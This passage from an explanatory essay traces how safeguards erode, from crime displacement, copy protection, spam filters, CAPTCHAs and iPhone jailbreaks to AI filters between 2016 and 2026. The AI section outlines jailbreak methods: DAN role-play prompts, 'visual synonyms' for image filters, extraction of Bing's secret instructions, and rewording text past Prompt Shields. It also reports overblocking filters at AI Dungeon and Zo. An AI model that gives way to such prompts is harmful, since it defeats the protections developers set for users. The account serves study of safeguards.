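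The size of any displacement matters, and so do background trends. Suppose burglaries on an estate fall from 200 to 100 a year after everyone gets better locks, while burglaries in the next neighbourhood rise from 100 to 130. If nothing changed in the rest of the city, perhaps 30 of the 100 prevented burglaries moved next door, for a net fall of 70. A simple tally of cases where crime moved would still count this one against the locks. But if burglary rose by 30% across the city that year, the neighbourhood's increase would be expected without any displacement, and the locks did better than they first appeared to.

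Displaced crime can also be hard to detect. Clarke quotes two British researchers, Robert Barr and Ken Pease, who pointed out that it may spread so thinly across places and types of crime that it can't be told apart from ordinary variation. Searching more places and more types of crime only makes the displaced crimes harder to pick out. A sceptic can therefore always say that the missing crimes went somewhere nobody looked, and no statistical study is likely to settle the question.

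Most of these figures contain little information about violence, which is their biggest gap for the story of the brick. Situational projects include cameras and street lighting as well as stronger locks, and a review that measures whether burglary rose next door may not show whether the remaining burglars have started to carry weapons. The reviews are therefore good evidence against the idea that crime simply moves, but much weaker evidence that the attacks which still happen stay the same.

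### School windows

School vandalism is closer to the brick story because the damage is often the aim. A burglar who can't break a window may look for an open door, which is no use to a vandal who came to break the window.

In Manchester, a task force on school vandalism defined the problem as "building security" and chose only target hardening. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of School Vandalism and Break-Ins* says this choice made the project less effective. However, the task force also had nobody to coordinate the work, and schools carried out only 15 of the 30 planned measures. Clarke mentions another scheme, to replace broken school windows with toughened glass, that proved too complicated for the maintenance staff to administer. Both are poor tests of whether strong glass works, and neither account mentions vandals returning with heavier tools.

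A project in Southampton changed the design and layout of schools, ran awareness activities for pupils and staff, and involved local residents. Over 18 months, reported burglary and damage fell by 90% and spending on repairs by 75%. The drops were large, but the figures come from the local police force, and the project made too many changes at once to tell how much each contributed.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Summary of Responses to School Vandalism & Break-ins* warns that physical barriers don't address a vandal's motives and that "potential offenders may see it as a challenge". It gives no figures for how often this happens, but the reasoning is plausible. A teenager who breaks windows for excitement or to impress friends has more reason to try a pane that everyone calls unbreakable than an ordinary one. Bramah's shop window had a similar effect on the men and boys of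 Piccadilly.

Barriers can also make a school look like a fortress, and they sometimes cost more than the damage they prevent. The Center therefore recommends combining them with measures that make vandalism less rewarding, such as repairing damage quickly. Clarke cites a study in which English schoolboys who admitted to recent vandalism said they would be more likely to damage a fence that already showed signs of it. The New York subway largely rid its trains of graffiti with a programme that included immediate cleaning, so that the painters never saw their work on display.

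Schools can also set aside money for repairs and let pupils spend whatever is left at the end of term. San Diego's schools tried switching off their lights at night and recorded a 33% fall in property crime over two years. Darkness makes it harder for intruders to work on locks and hinges, and any light inside the building is easy to spot. But other schools have had good results with bright lighting, and the Center reports no consensus on which works better.

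### What favours displacement and what favours a lasting fall

Individual cases explain the mixed results better than the averages do. The table gives five that Clarke describes.

| Measure | Effect on the targeted crime | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fares and safes on New York buses | Far fewer bus robberies | More robberies in the subway |
| Property marking in Ottawa | Fewer burglaries in homes that took part | Possibly more in homes that did not |
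| Enforcement of helmet laws in West Germany, 1980–86 | Over 100,000 fewer motorcycle thefts | A few thousand more car thefts, fewer bicycle thefts |
| Anti-bandit screens in London post offices | Fewer robberies over the counter | Fewer other robberies of staff and customers |
| Cameras on a few of 80 English buses | Less damage on those buses | Less damage across the whole fleet |

Helmet laws made stealing a motorcycle on impulse much riskier, because police could easily spot a thief without a helmet. Most of these thieves apparently wanted a thrill or a ride home. A bicycle offers little of either, and a car is harder to steal and takes different skills to drive. Bus robbers had a much closer substitute in the subway, where people also carried cash. Displacement is most likely when another target offers the same reward for little extra effort.

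Partial coverage leaves unprotected targets for offenders to turn to. Older cars on British roads had no steering locks, and homes without marked property may have been such targets in Ottawa. West Germany required locks on all cars, and an AI company can similarly change the filter for all its own users overnight, but some users can still turn to an open-weight model. Partial coverage does less harm when offenders can't tell what is protected. Children on the English buses seem to have believed that most of the fleet had cameras, or at least to have been unsure which buses did.

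Displacement also depends on how much people want the result. Clarke argues that few offenders need to commit a fixed amount of crime however hard or risky it becomes, and that many will settle for less or stop. In the cost model from the window screen story, these people's gain is only slightly above the cost of entry. Professional burglars have much more to gain. In January 1851, six months before Hobbs embarrassed his firm, a Mr Chubb told the Society of Arts that the best burglars "quietly dropped" a job if the locks were too strong, but that if they saw a weakness, they would watch a house for as long as it took and bribe the servants. Chubb had a commercial interest in saying this because he sold locks, but the robberies of the next fifteen years support the second half of his account.

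The most lasting falls in crime seem to come from measures that reduce the reward as well as making the crime harder. On Kirkholt, a housing estate in the north of England, a programme strengthened recently burgled homes and removed many of the coin-operated gas and electricity meters. Burglaries fell from 526 in the year before the programme to 132 three years later. Homes that had received no new locks benefited too, because thieves could no longer count on finding a meter full of coins.

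## Copy protection, web and spam filters, CAPTCHAs and phone locks

A workaround for a software lock can spread as easily as a published jailbreak, but the maker can sometimes change every copy of the lock in a day, which Chubb could never do. Publishers, email providers and phone makers have been through the safeguard cycle many times since the 1980s. Some safeguards collapsed, some are still contested with neither side winning, some became steadily more expensive to beat, and some mainly displaced the activity they were meant to stop.

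### Copy protection

Computer games of the 1980s often asked the player to type in a word from the printed manual. People with pirated disks had no manual until photocopiers became common and manuals were copied too. Publishers then tried the code wheel, a stack of paper discs that the player turned to find the answer to a question on the screen. Nobody could photocopy a whole wheel, but people took wheels apart and copied the discs, or worked out the formula behind the answers. Because a wheel held much less information than a manual, it was easier to copy once somebody had the formula. Publishers went back to manuals, some with colours that ordinary photocopiers could not reproduce, and later relied on the CD-ROM itself.

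Film studios encrypted DVDs with a system that had a short, 40-bit key and no way to withdraw a leaked key. In 1999 a small program called DeCSS defeated it. The studios could not replace the system without leaving millions of existing players unable to play new discs.

The successor system, AACS, arrived in 2006 for the high-definition formats HD DVD and Blu-ray, with 128-bit keys that the licensing body could revoke. Every approved player holds a set of device keys, which it uses with a block of data on the disc to calculate the key to the film. If a player's keys leak, the licensing body changes the block on later discs so that the leaked keys no longer work on them, and the player's owner has to install an update to watch new films. Discs already in the shops keep the old block, so the leaked keys will always open them.

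In April 2007 the licensing body revoked the keys of two popular software players in this way. The dates for some versions of the block show roughly how long each one worked.

| Version of the key block | First discs | First known circumvention | Time it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 13 February 2007 | 301 days |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | broken 5 days before release |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
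| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | less than a day |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | 179 days |

Version 12 lasted about six months, so neither side was steadily winning. But a software player has to keep the key in the computer's memory while it decrypts a film, and the computer belongs to the person the studio wants to hide the key from. The licensing body kept issuing new versions into the 2020s, but none removed this weakness.

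It also sent legal notices to websites that displayed the first key. Some administrators at the news site Digg and at Wikipedia began deleting the key, but users kept posting it, which was easy because a key is only a short number. Both sites eventually let it stay.

Denuvo, Irdeto's protection system for PC games, lasted longer. Its checks run inside each game's own code, so crackers traditionally had to remove the protection one game at a time. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* describes how long successive versions held. The 2014 version held for about a month. An upgrade held for about a year and a half, until cracked games began to appear on release day in 2017. In 2018 Denuvo added another layer to disguise its code, and cracks again took weeks or months until crackers fully defeated that version in 2019. Between 2020 and 2025 only two people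 seem to have been working on cracks for new versions, and most protected games stayed uncracked.

Publishers who buy copy protection are mainly paying to delay cracks. Heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* describes a study by Volckmann that compared the sales of cracked and uncracked Denuvo games. Over the first twelve weeks, cracked games earned 15% less on average, with a median loss of 20%. After that, cracking made almost no difference. The games that attract crackers may differ from the others in ways that also affect sales, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, if a game would otherwise earn $50 million in those weeks, a 15% loss is $7.5 million, and protection that lasts until the fourth month prevents nearly all of it. Several publishers have removed Denuvo from their games once the early sales were over.

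In 2026 the wait for pirated copies of Denuvo games fell from weeks to hours, according to TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses*. In December 2025 a group called MKDev had published a new method, in which a program runs beneath the operating system and feeds false data to Denuvo. This leaves the game mostly intact and is much less work than removing the protection. Maruccia, in *Denuvo may have reached the end*, wrote that every Denuvo game on the PC could now be cracked or bypassed, except for a few virtual-reality titles.

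People who use the new method have to turn off some of Windows' main security protections and trust an anonymous programmer with full control of their computer. That leaves some demand for full cracks, which still take time. Pirates could play *Resident Evil Requiem* within hours by the new method, but the game was on sale for 41 days before someone removed its protection entirely, according to Flores, in *A Denuvo Game From 2026 Has Been Fully Cracked By Pirates*. Irdeto promised updates against the bypass. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that Irdeto also sued the anonymous cracker voices38 in September under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law that forbids breaking such protections.

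The suit's clearest effect was on DenuvOwO, a group Irdeto had not sued. The group had bypassed the protection of more than 60 games but reportedly disbanded within two weeks. *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026) repeats a forum user's guess that the group's releases contain its source code, which would make it easy for others to continue the work. Voices38 wrote that everything would continue as normal, then published nothing for over a month. GSMinfo's *Куди зник voices38, найвідоміший зламувач Denuvo* noted the silence but warned that it might have other causes. In October a court approved nine requests for data that might identify voices38; Irdeto had first asked for 46. By then new cracks were appearing again, according to *Denuvo gegen Voices38* (Frank, 2026). In November voices38 cracked *Phantom Blade Zero* less than a month after its release,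 according to eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero’s Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked*. Denuvo had protected games for longer than that in most of the 2020s, though a few weeks is still much better than a few hours.

### Web filters

Parents, schools and employers began buying web filters in the mid-1990s. The first ones relied on word lists and blocked harmless text that contained a listed word. *Over-Filtering The Internet* (Smith, 2025) quotes the founder of Net Nanny, who explained in 1995 that his program shut everything down whenever "sex" or "What's your name?" appeared on the screen. SurfWatch blocked a White House page about the Clinton and Gore families because its address contained the word "couples". WebSense blocked news reports about the president's impeachment. Residents of Scunthorpe, an English town whose name contains an obscene word, had trouble with so many filters that programmers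 still call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem.

Some of the blocking was deliberate. In 1997 the gay rights organisation GLAAD criticised several products for blocking gay and lesbian websites. SurfWatch stopped blocking them. A spokesman for CyberSitter said the criticism had helped its sales, which suggests that some customers wanted blocks that others considered errors.

Caroline Richardson and colleagues measured the trade-off in a 2002 study in the medical journal *JAMA*. They tested filters on pornographic sites and on sites with health information. On the loosest settings, the filters blocked 87% of the pornography and wrongly blocked 1.4% of the health sites. The strictest settings blocked 91% of the pornography, four percentage points more, but also 24% of the health sites, about 17 times as many.

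Users found ways round the filters almost at once. Bennett Haselton founded the site Peacefire as a teenager and ran it from 1996 to about 2015. It published lists of wrongly blocked pages and operated other sites that fetched blocked pages for visitors. Filter makers could block each of these sites, but Haselton could then open another. In 2000 two programmers released cphack, which displayed Cyber Patrol's secret list of blocked sites and could turn the filter off. Cyber Patrol's owner sued, but later that year the US government made an exception to the DMCA for people who decrypt such lists to see what a filter blocks.

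Congress meanwhile required schools and libraries that wanted certain federal funds to install filters. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2003, partly because a librarian could turn the filter off for any adult who asked. After that the filters stayed in place whether or not they worked well. Haselton wrote in 2024 that his own workarounds were obsolete because virtual private networks (VPNs), which send a user's traffic through a computer somewhere else, worked better and were easier to use.

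Governments have since moved from filtering pages to checking users' ages. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, sites with pornography have had to verify visitors' ages since July 2025, for example with an identity document or a face scan. Proton, a company that sells a VPN, reported that its British sign-ups rose by more than 1,400% within hours of the rule taking effect. The figure comes without a baseline, and many of those customers were presumably adults who didn't want to show identification to a pornography site. Still, it suggests that a national check mostly moves traffic to addresses in other countries. Websites can also withdraw from a place, as the social network Bluesky did in August 2025 when it blocked access from Mississippi rather than check every user's age, as a new state law required.

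Smith objects to age checks mainly because a measure aimed at children changes the internet for everyone, since adults must identify themselves too. He also thinks teenagers will get round the checks. If he is right on both points, the checks burden the people who obey them more than the people they are supposed to stop. But he offers no measurements, and the checks may well stop a nine-year-old who stumbled on a page, even if a sixteen-year-old would persist.

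### Spam filters

Email providers have fought unwanted bulk email, or spam, since the 1990s. They have never stopped it, but most people now see very little of it. Early filters blocked particular words and senders. In 2002, the programmer Paul Graham's essay *A Plan for Spam* popularized a statistical method. His program counted how often each word appeared in a user's spam and in their wanted mail, and used the counts to estimate the probability that a message containing that word was spam. It then combined the probabilities of the most telling words in a new message.

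For two words with spam probabilities p₁ and p₂, the combined probability is p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)). If one word has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.8, the message scores about 0.97. A third word that mostly appears in wanted mail, with a probability of 0.1, lowers the score to 0.8. Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages in his own mailbox and blocked nothing he wanted.

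Spammers soon got around this arithmetic by padding their messages with innocent words, misspelling suspicious ones or putting the text into pictures. Filter makers responded by reading the text in the pictures and giving more weight to who had sent a message. Large webmail companies have a further advantage, because when a few hundred users mark a message as spam, the company can block it for everyone else within minutes. A successful workaround may therefore last only a few hours.

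Google said in 2015 that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox was spam, and that under 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. These are the company's own figures, and users who never check their spam folder won't report wanted mail that ended up there. Spammers kept sending spam, however. The security company Kaspersky classified more than 80% of the world's email as spam around 2010, and still a little under half in the mid-2020s.

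Spam survives because sending it costs almost nothing. In 2008 Chris Kanich and colleagues at two Californian universities took over part of a spam network and measured what its advertisements for medicines would have earned. Almost 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,700, or roughly $8 per million messages. Spam is profitable as long as d × r × m is greater than c, where d is the share of messages that reach an inbox, r is the share of those that lead to a sale, m is the profit on a sale and c is the cost of sending one message. If a filter lowers d enough to make spam unprofitable, sending more messages only adds to the loss. The spammer then needs a cheaper way to send (often other people's hijacked computers) or a more profitable fraud.

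Many spammers turned to fraud. In 2024 the FBI recorded losses of about $2.8 billion from schemes in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier and ask a company for a payment. These messages barely affect the spam rate because they are few, carefully written and addressed to one person. A Gmail user who sees almost no spam is better off than in 2003, but the 0.1% spam rate is a poor measure of how much money people lose by email. Spammers have also moved to text messages and messaging apps.

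### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a test that a website uses to tell people from programs. In 1997, people were using programs to flood AltaVista, then a leading search engine, with web addresses in order to manipulate its rankings. AltaVista's engineers asked each visitor to type out distorted letters, which cut automated submissions by more than 95%. A group at Carnegie Mellon University, including Luis von Ahn, soon named such tests CAPTCHAs. The group argued that the tests would protect websites as long as programs failed them, and that a program able to pass them would be an advance in computer vision.

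Computer vision improved, and in 2003 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik wrote a program that read 92% of the images in a CAPTCHA that Yahoo used. Designers responded with heavier distortion and letters that ran together. By 2014 Google had a system that read the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy, and the company began replacing the letters with a checkbox and puzzles in which users pick out pictures of things like traffic lights. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich reported a program that solved all the Google picture puzzles they tested it on, compared with about 70% for earlier programs.

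CAPTCHAs could also be bypassed without computer vision. Businesses in low-wage countries employed people to solve them for others, and in 2010 Marti Motoyama and colleagues found prices as low as $1 per thousand. No improvement in the puzzle can stop this, because the solver is human. At that price, the test adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each account, which deters someone who wants a million worthless accounts but not someone who expects to earn a cent from each.

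Over time, people did worse on the tests that were meant to let them through. In a study published in 2023, Andrew Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs. On distorted text, the participants took 9 to 15 seconds and were right 50% to 84% of the time. Published attack programs took less than a second and were up to 99.8% accurate. At that point no level of difficulty works, because a puzzle hard enough to stop the programs will stop most people first.

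Websites still use puzzles but rely on them less. Google's 2018 version shows most visitors no puzzle and instead scores their behavior on the site. The Zurich researchers found that the picture puzzles, too, depended heavily on a visitor's cookies and browsing history. Sites now check whether they have reason to trust a visitor, much as email providers do with senders.

### Phone jailbreaks

The word "jailbreak" came to AI from the iPhone. Apple allows iPhones to run only the software it has approved, and a phone jailbreak uses a security flaw to remove that restriction. The first jailbreak appeared within weeks of the iPhone's release in 2007. For several years, owners could expect a new one soon after each new version of the operating system, and many used it to install apps or change the look of the screen.

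Apple fixed each flaw in its next update, and the gap between an iOS release and its first jailbreak grew. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026) reports that the first jailbreak for iOS 26 appeared on 7 August 2026, 326 days after the system's release. The tool worked only on versions 26.0 and 26.0.1, and only on devices with chips that Apple had introduced in 2018 and 2019. Apple had released iOS 26.6 eleven days earlier, and *About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6* (2026) gives a long list of the flaws it fixed. According to iClarified's *iPhone Jailbreak Guide* (2026), the iPhone 16 and 17 have no public jailbreak. For the iPhone 12 to 15, the newest version anyone can jailbreak is iOS 17.3.1, from early 2024.

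An iPhone owner who has updated usually can't go back to an older version. An iPhone needs Apple's approval to install a version of iOS, and Apple stops approving old ones. Apple couldn't fix one flaw with a software update because it was in the hardware of iPhones up to the iPhone X. Those phones can't run iOS 17 or later, so the workaround still exists, but on fewer and fewer of the phones people use.

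iDownloadBlog's *jailbreaking iPhones is officially a thing of the past*, an opinion piece from 2025 by a writer who had covered the hobby for years, gives several reasons for the decline. Apple made the software much harder to attack, paid researchers to report flaws, and hired some of the best jailbreakers. It also added many of the features that people used to jailbreak for, such as widgets and custom lock screens. The writer's claim that no jailbreak existed for anything newer than iOS 16 went out of date in August 2026, but a tool that arrives after 326 days for phones about six years old fits his general account.

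Prices support the same conclusion. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes Apple's security engineers, who say that the spyware used against iPhones relies on chains of flaws that "cost millions of dollars" and targets very few people. Apple has an obvious interest in saying so, but independent offers are of similar size. Zerodium, a company that bought undisclosed flaws and sold them to governments, offered $1 million in 2015 for a remote iPhone jailbreak and $2 million in 2019 for one that needed no action by the victim. In October 2025 Apple raised its own highest basic reward for reported flaws to $2 million.

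These are advertised prices, and they can also fall. In 2020 Zerodium stopped buying some types of iPhone flaw for a few months because researchers were offering it too many. The prices are also for remote attacks on strangers' phones, which are harder than modifying a phone in hand. But the market helps explain why free jailbreaks became rare. A flaw loses its value to a spyware company once Apple knows about it, so anyone who publishes a jailbreak may be giving up a lot of money. The remaining flaws go to customers who can afford them, and most ordinary iPhone owners will never encounter one.

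### What separates the outcomes

DVD encryption, the CAPTCHA puzzle and Blu-ray's keys all failed, although revoking Blu-ray keys gave the studios a few months of protection at a time. Only the contest between spammers and filters is stable, at least for the person reading the mail. Jailbreaking became harder, and web filters and age checks mostly pushed the activity they targeted elsewhere. Denuvo's game protection was hard to beat for five years and looked close to failing in early 2026, but by the end of that year crackers were again taking weeks to break a new game.

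Four conditions might explain these differences: whether the defender can update the safeguard centrally, whether one success can be copied to everyone, whether the defender can trace attempts, and whether the law backs the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Outcome | Central updates | One success serves everyone | Attempts traceable | Legal backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption | Collapse | No | Yes | No | Yes |
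| Blu-ray encryption | Collapse with delays | New discs only | Yes, for discs already sold | Rarely | Yes |
| Denuvo | Unsettled | Yes, but not for pirated copies | Yes, for each cracked game | Rarely | Yes |
| Web filters and age checks | Displacement | Yes | Yes | Partly | Often required by law |
| Spam filters | Stable contest | Yes | Briefly | Often | Partly |
| CAPTCHA puzzles | Collapse | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unsettled |
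| iPhone restrictions | Rising cost | Yes | On some chips and versions | Rarely | Weak in the US |

The clearest difference between the iPhone and the DVD is central updating. Apple can send a repair to hundreds of millions of phones, but the studios could not change DVD players that people already owned. It also matters whether an attacker has to get past the protection repeatedly. A spammer has to get every message through the filter, so a patch affects all later spam. Someone who has copied a film doesn't have to get past its protection again. Similarly, the games that pirates already have will still run however often Irdeto strengthens Denuvo.

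Copying a workaround makes the most difference when it works on many targets. When crackers had to take Denuvo apart separately for each game, two people could not keep up with new releases, and most games stayed protected. A method that worked on many games with little change cut the wait for a crack to hours. Phone jailbreak tools are just as easy to download, but each works only on certain chips and software versions, and on fewer phones as owners update.

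Tracing helps even when the defender never learns anyone's name. Email providers mostly judge a sender by its record, and since 2024 Google has required bulk senders to prove which domain their mail comes from and to keep complaints below 0.3%. A spammer who ruins one domain's reputation has to build a reputation for another. In November 2008 internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose machines controlled several large spam networks. The world's spam fell by more than half almost overnight, but recovered within months. Age checks also use tracing, but they burden every visitor, and a VPN hides the visitor's location, the one fact the site depends on.

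Legal backing explains the least about which protections last. Breaking DVD encryption was illegal in the United States, but the encryption failed anyway, while jailbreaking a phone has been lawful there since 2010 and has become rare. The law seems to deter mainly people who can be found or fear they might be. DenuvOwO left at the first lawsuit, while voices38, whose name Irdeto still did not know, continued. Companies are easier to reach because they have offices and bank accounts. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes a case about SearchGuard, the system Google uses to keep automated programs out of its search results. The court let Reddit proceed with claims that SerpApi had supplied a tool for getting past SearchGuard and that Perplexity, an AI search company, had used the tool. This early ruling addressed only whether the claims were plausible, but if Reddit wins, businesses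 that sell ways around such checks will face legal risk as well as updates that block their tools.

The CAPTCHA does not fit the pattern. Google could update its puzzles centrally at any time and could see a good deal about who was solving them, but the puzzles failed because they depended on a difference between people and machines that disappeared. Spam filters do not depend on a single fact, since a provider can check the words, the sender, the links and the complaints, and rely on one when another stops working. A safeguard that rests on one assumption may last for years and then suddenly become useless, however well the defender maintains it.

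The conditions also concern only how hard the workaround is, but jailbreaking declined partly because people had less reason to do it. Many people had wanted a jailbroken phone for its widgets, which Apple later added. Spammers still want money, and email providers can't offer them a legitimate way to get it.

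## Filters on AI systems from 2016 to 2026

The safeguard cycle is harder to follow with AI systems than with DVDs or iPhones, because AI companies seldom announce what they have patched. In several well-known cases the developer changed something, but outsiders can't be sure that a workaround prompted the change, or that the next workaround was a response to it.

### Tay, 2016

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. The company's XiaoIce chatbot already had about 40 million users in China. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the research executive Peter Lee wrote that the team had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies and stress-tested the bot. Within 24 hours a group of users exploited a weakness the team had overlooked, and Tay was posting racist and abusive messages. Microsoft complained of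 "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

Microsoft took Tay offline. A week after the launch, it accidentally put the bot back on Twitter during a test, and Tay posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Lee had said his team was working on the specific weakness, but Microsoft never relaunched Tay.

Tay therefore completed only half of the cycle. It is also unclear whether the filter prompted the attack, since people who enjoy making a company's chatbot say something vile would probably have tried it without a filter. In December 2016 Microsoft released another chatbot, Zo, which avoided politics and religion. If that was a patch, it caused false positives, because Zo also cut off harmless remarks that touched on those subjects.

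### AI Dungeon, 2021

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model and the player write a story together. Latitude, a start-up in Utah, launched it in late 2019, and six weeks later it had over a million players. The game later moved to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful model. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* recounts that in 2021 a new monitoring system at OpenAI revealed that some players were using the game to produce sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude explains in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it could either adopt OpenAI's filter, which also blocked ordinary adventure-game subjects such as fantasy violence, or build its own in a hurry.

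Latitude built a filter and began testing it on 26 April without telling the players. The filter mistakenly flagged text about an eight-year-old laptop. Latitude's staff also began to read flagged stories, including private ones. An automatic system banned some players by mistake, and others lost their accounts over text that the model had written. Players later discovered unsafe material in the data that Latitude had used to adapt the model, and Latitude then found more in OpenAI's underlying model.

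According to Utah Business, the game's rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6. A researcher quoted by Vice estimated that almost half of the players had written sexual stories, so the filter alarmed many more people than the small minority it was aimed at. Within days, over 6,000 people had joined the online chat group of NovelAI, a new rival that had not yet released anything to play. NovelAI used GPT-Neo, an open-weight model that OpenAI did not control.

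In mid-August, about 16 weeks after the test began, Latitude stopped reading private stories and began sending requests that triggered OpenAI's filter to one of its own models, which was slower but let the player continue. Anthropic does much the same when it passes some biology questions to a weaker model. Latitude later changed its main supplier. Under its current policy, described in AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, it doesn't moderate unpublished single-player stories and puts limits on the AI instead.

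Little of this was a safeguard cycle. The players who went to NovelAI were an example of displacement, and Latitude revised its filter because of false positives and complaints about privacy. Those were reasons to loosen the filter, whereas workarounds lead developers to make filters stricter.

### Image generators, 2022

OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022. The company had removed many violent and sexual images from the training data and also filtered users' prompts. Its risk report described a workaround that it called "visual synonyms", in which a user describes how a forbidden thing looks without naming it. This workaround was a response to the safeguard, since users would not need such descriptions if the plain word worked. OpenAI concluded that a good prompt filter would have to learn which pictures a prompt leads to, as well as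 which words it contains.

Stability AI, by contrast, released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model in August. The filter that checked the finished pictures ran on the user's own computer, where anyone able to edit the program could turn it off. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, published in October, Javier Rando and colleagues reverse-engineered the poorly documented filter and found that it blocked sexual content but ignored violence.

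For version 2, released in November, Stability AI removed most nudity from the training pictures so that the model itself would be worse at producing it. Users complained that the model had also become worse at drawing people. Many kept using the earlier version, which the company could not recall. About two weeks later, Stability AI released version 2.1 with less strict filtering of the training data.

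### ChatGPT's first months

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after training it to avoid things such as hate speech and helping with crime. In December a 22-year-old student called Walker found that it would answer some forbidden questions if he first asked it to play a character who had no rules. He named the character DAN and posted his prompt on Reddit. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) reports that the prompt stopped working for some users within days, at least on certain subjects. Others changed the wording until it worked again and posted numbered versions. Version 5, which put more pressure on the chatbot to stay in character, appeared on 4 February 2023. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* mentions two successors and calls the result "something like an arms race".

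This closely matches the story of the window screen, except that the patches are unconfirmed. People reworded the prompt because the old wording had failed, and said so publicly. But OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, and Walker and the others only suspected that the company was closing loopholes. It could have been doing so, since its technology chief, Mira Murati, had said in December that it was updating the model every week. But ChatGPT chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail for one person and work for another without any patch.

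### Bing Chat, 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot with similar technology to its Bing search engine. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student on leave, soon got it to reveal its code name, Sydney, and the instructions Microsoft had given it, which included keeping them secret. The technology site Ars Technica reported that his wording had stopped working by the next day and that he then extracted the instructions by another method. If Microsoft had blocked the first wording, as Liu assumed, the cycle of workaround, fix and new workaround took about two days.

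Long conversations also sometimes made the chatbot "emotional" or confused, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day (a turn is one question and its reply). Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explains that very long sessions could confuse the model, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

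A limit on turns is a safeguard but not a filter, because it applies regardless of what users write. It leaves fewer turns for manipulating a chatbot, but also for ordinary tasks such as planning a holiday. Five days later, after plenty of feedback, the company announced in Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* that it would start raising the limits. By 25 March users had 20 turns a session and 200 a day, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). As with AI Dungeon, the developer loosened a hasty safeguard that had mostly inconvenienced people who weren't attacking the system.

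### Microsoft's prompt checks, 2024

In March 2024 Microsoft announced Prompt Shields, filters for companies that build their own assistants on its Azure service. One filter checks what the user writes for signs of a jailbreak, and another checks documents the model will read for hidden instructions. The month before, Microsoft had investigated strange and harmful replies from its Copilot chatbot and concluded that users had deliberately provoked them. In *Microsoft knows you love tricking its AI chatbots into doing weird stuff*, Davalos (2024) reports that Sarah Bird, who is responsible for the safety of Microsoft's AI products, called jailbreaks "an inherent weakness of the model technology" and said that developers therefore can't rely on the model alone.

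Microsoft had already offered an early version of the jailbreak check in November 2023, so it would probably have released the filters even without the Copilot incidents. The filters also created a need for new workarounds. In 2025 William Hackett and colleagues tested six filters of this type, including Microsoft's, and found that changing how a text was written could sometimes get every attempt through. They were researchers studying filters, so their result doesn't show how many ordinary users did the same.

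The table compares how long each developer took to respond.

| Problem | Developer's response | Time taken | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts by Tay | Withdrew the chatbot | About a day | No patched version |
| Wrong blocks in AI Dungeon | Sent blocked requests to another model | About 16 weeks | Fewer wrong blocks |
| Stable Diffusion's removable filter | Removed nudity from training data | About 3 months | Many users kept the old version |
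| ChatGPT's role-play prompts | Unconfirmed patches | Days | Users reworded the prompts |
| Leak of Bing Chat's instructions | Unconfirmed patch | About a day | Liu used another method |
| Bing Chat's long conversations | Limited the number of turns | 10 days | Microsoft raised the limit |
| Copilot's harmful replies | Announced filters already in development | About a month | Researchers got past the filters |

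The two fastest rounds were those in which users could see immediately that a prompt had failed and only had to change some words. Stability AI, by contrast, had to train a new model, which took months, and by then the old one was on thousands of computers.

### How long shared jailbreaks kept working

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) looked beyond the few famous prompts that news reports follow. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts, dated from December 2022 to December 2023, from Reddit, prompt-sharing websites, public datasets and Discord, a chat service with many private groups. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, which they grouped by similarity into 131 families, most of them small. The small families lasted 42 days on average and appeared in about two places, while the 11 largest lasted 208 days on average and appeared in seven. One very effective prompt stayed online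 for more than 240 days.

These figures measure how long people kept sharing a prompt, which may be longer than the prompt worked. So the researchers also tested 55 jailbreaks from the large families on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT. They attached the jailbreaks to 390 questions that OpenAI's rules barred the model from answering, on subjects from fraud to legal advice, and asked each question five times.

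| Version of GPT-3.5 | Answered without a jailbreak | Answered with an average jailbreak | Answered with the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41% | 69% | nearly 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41% | 67% | nearly 100% |
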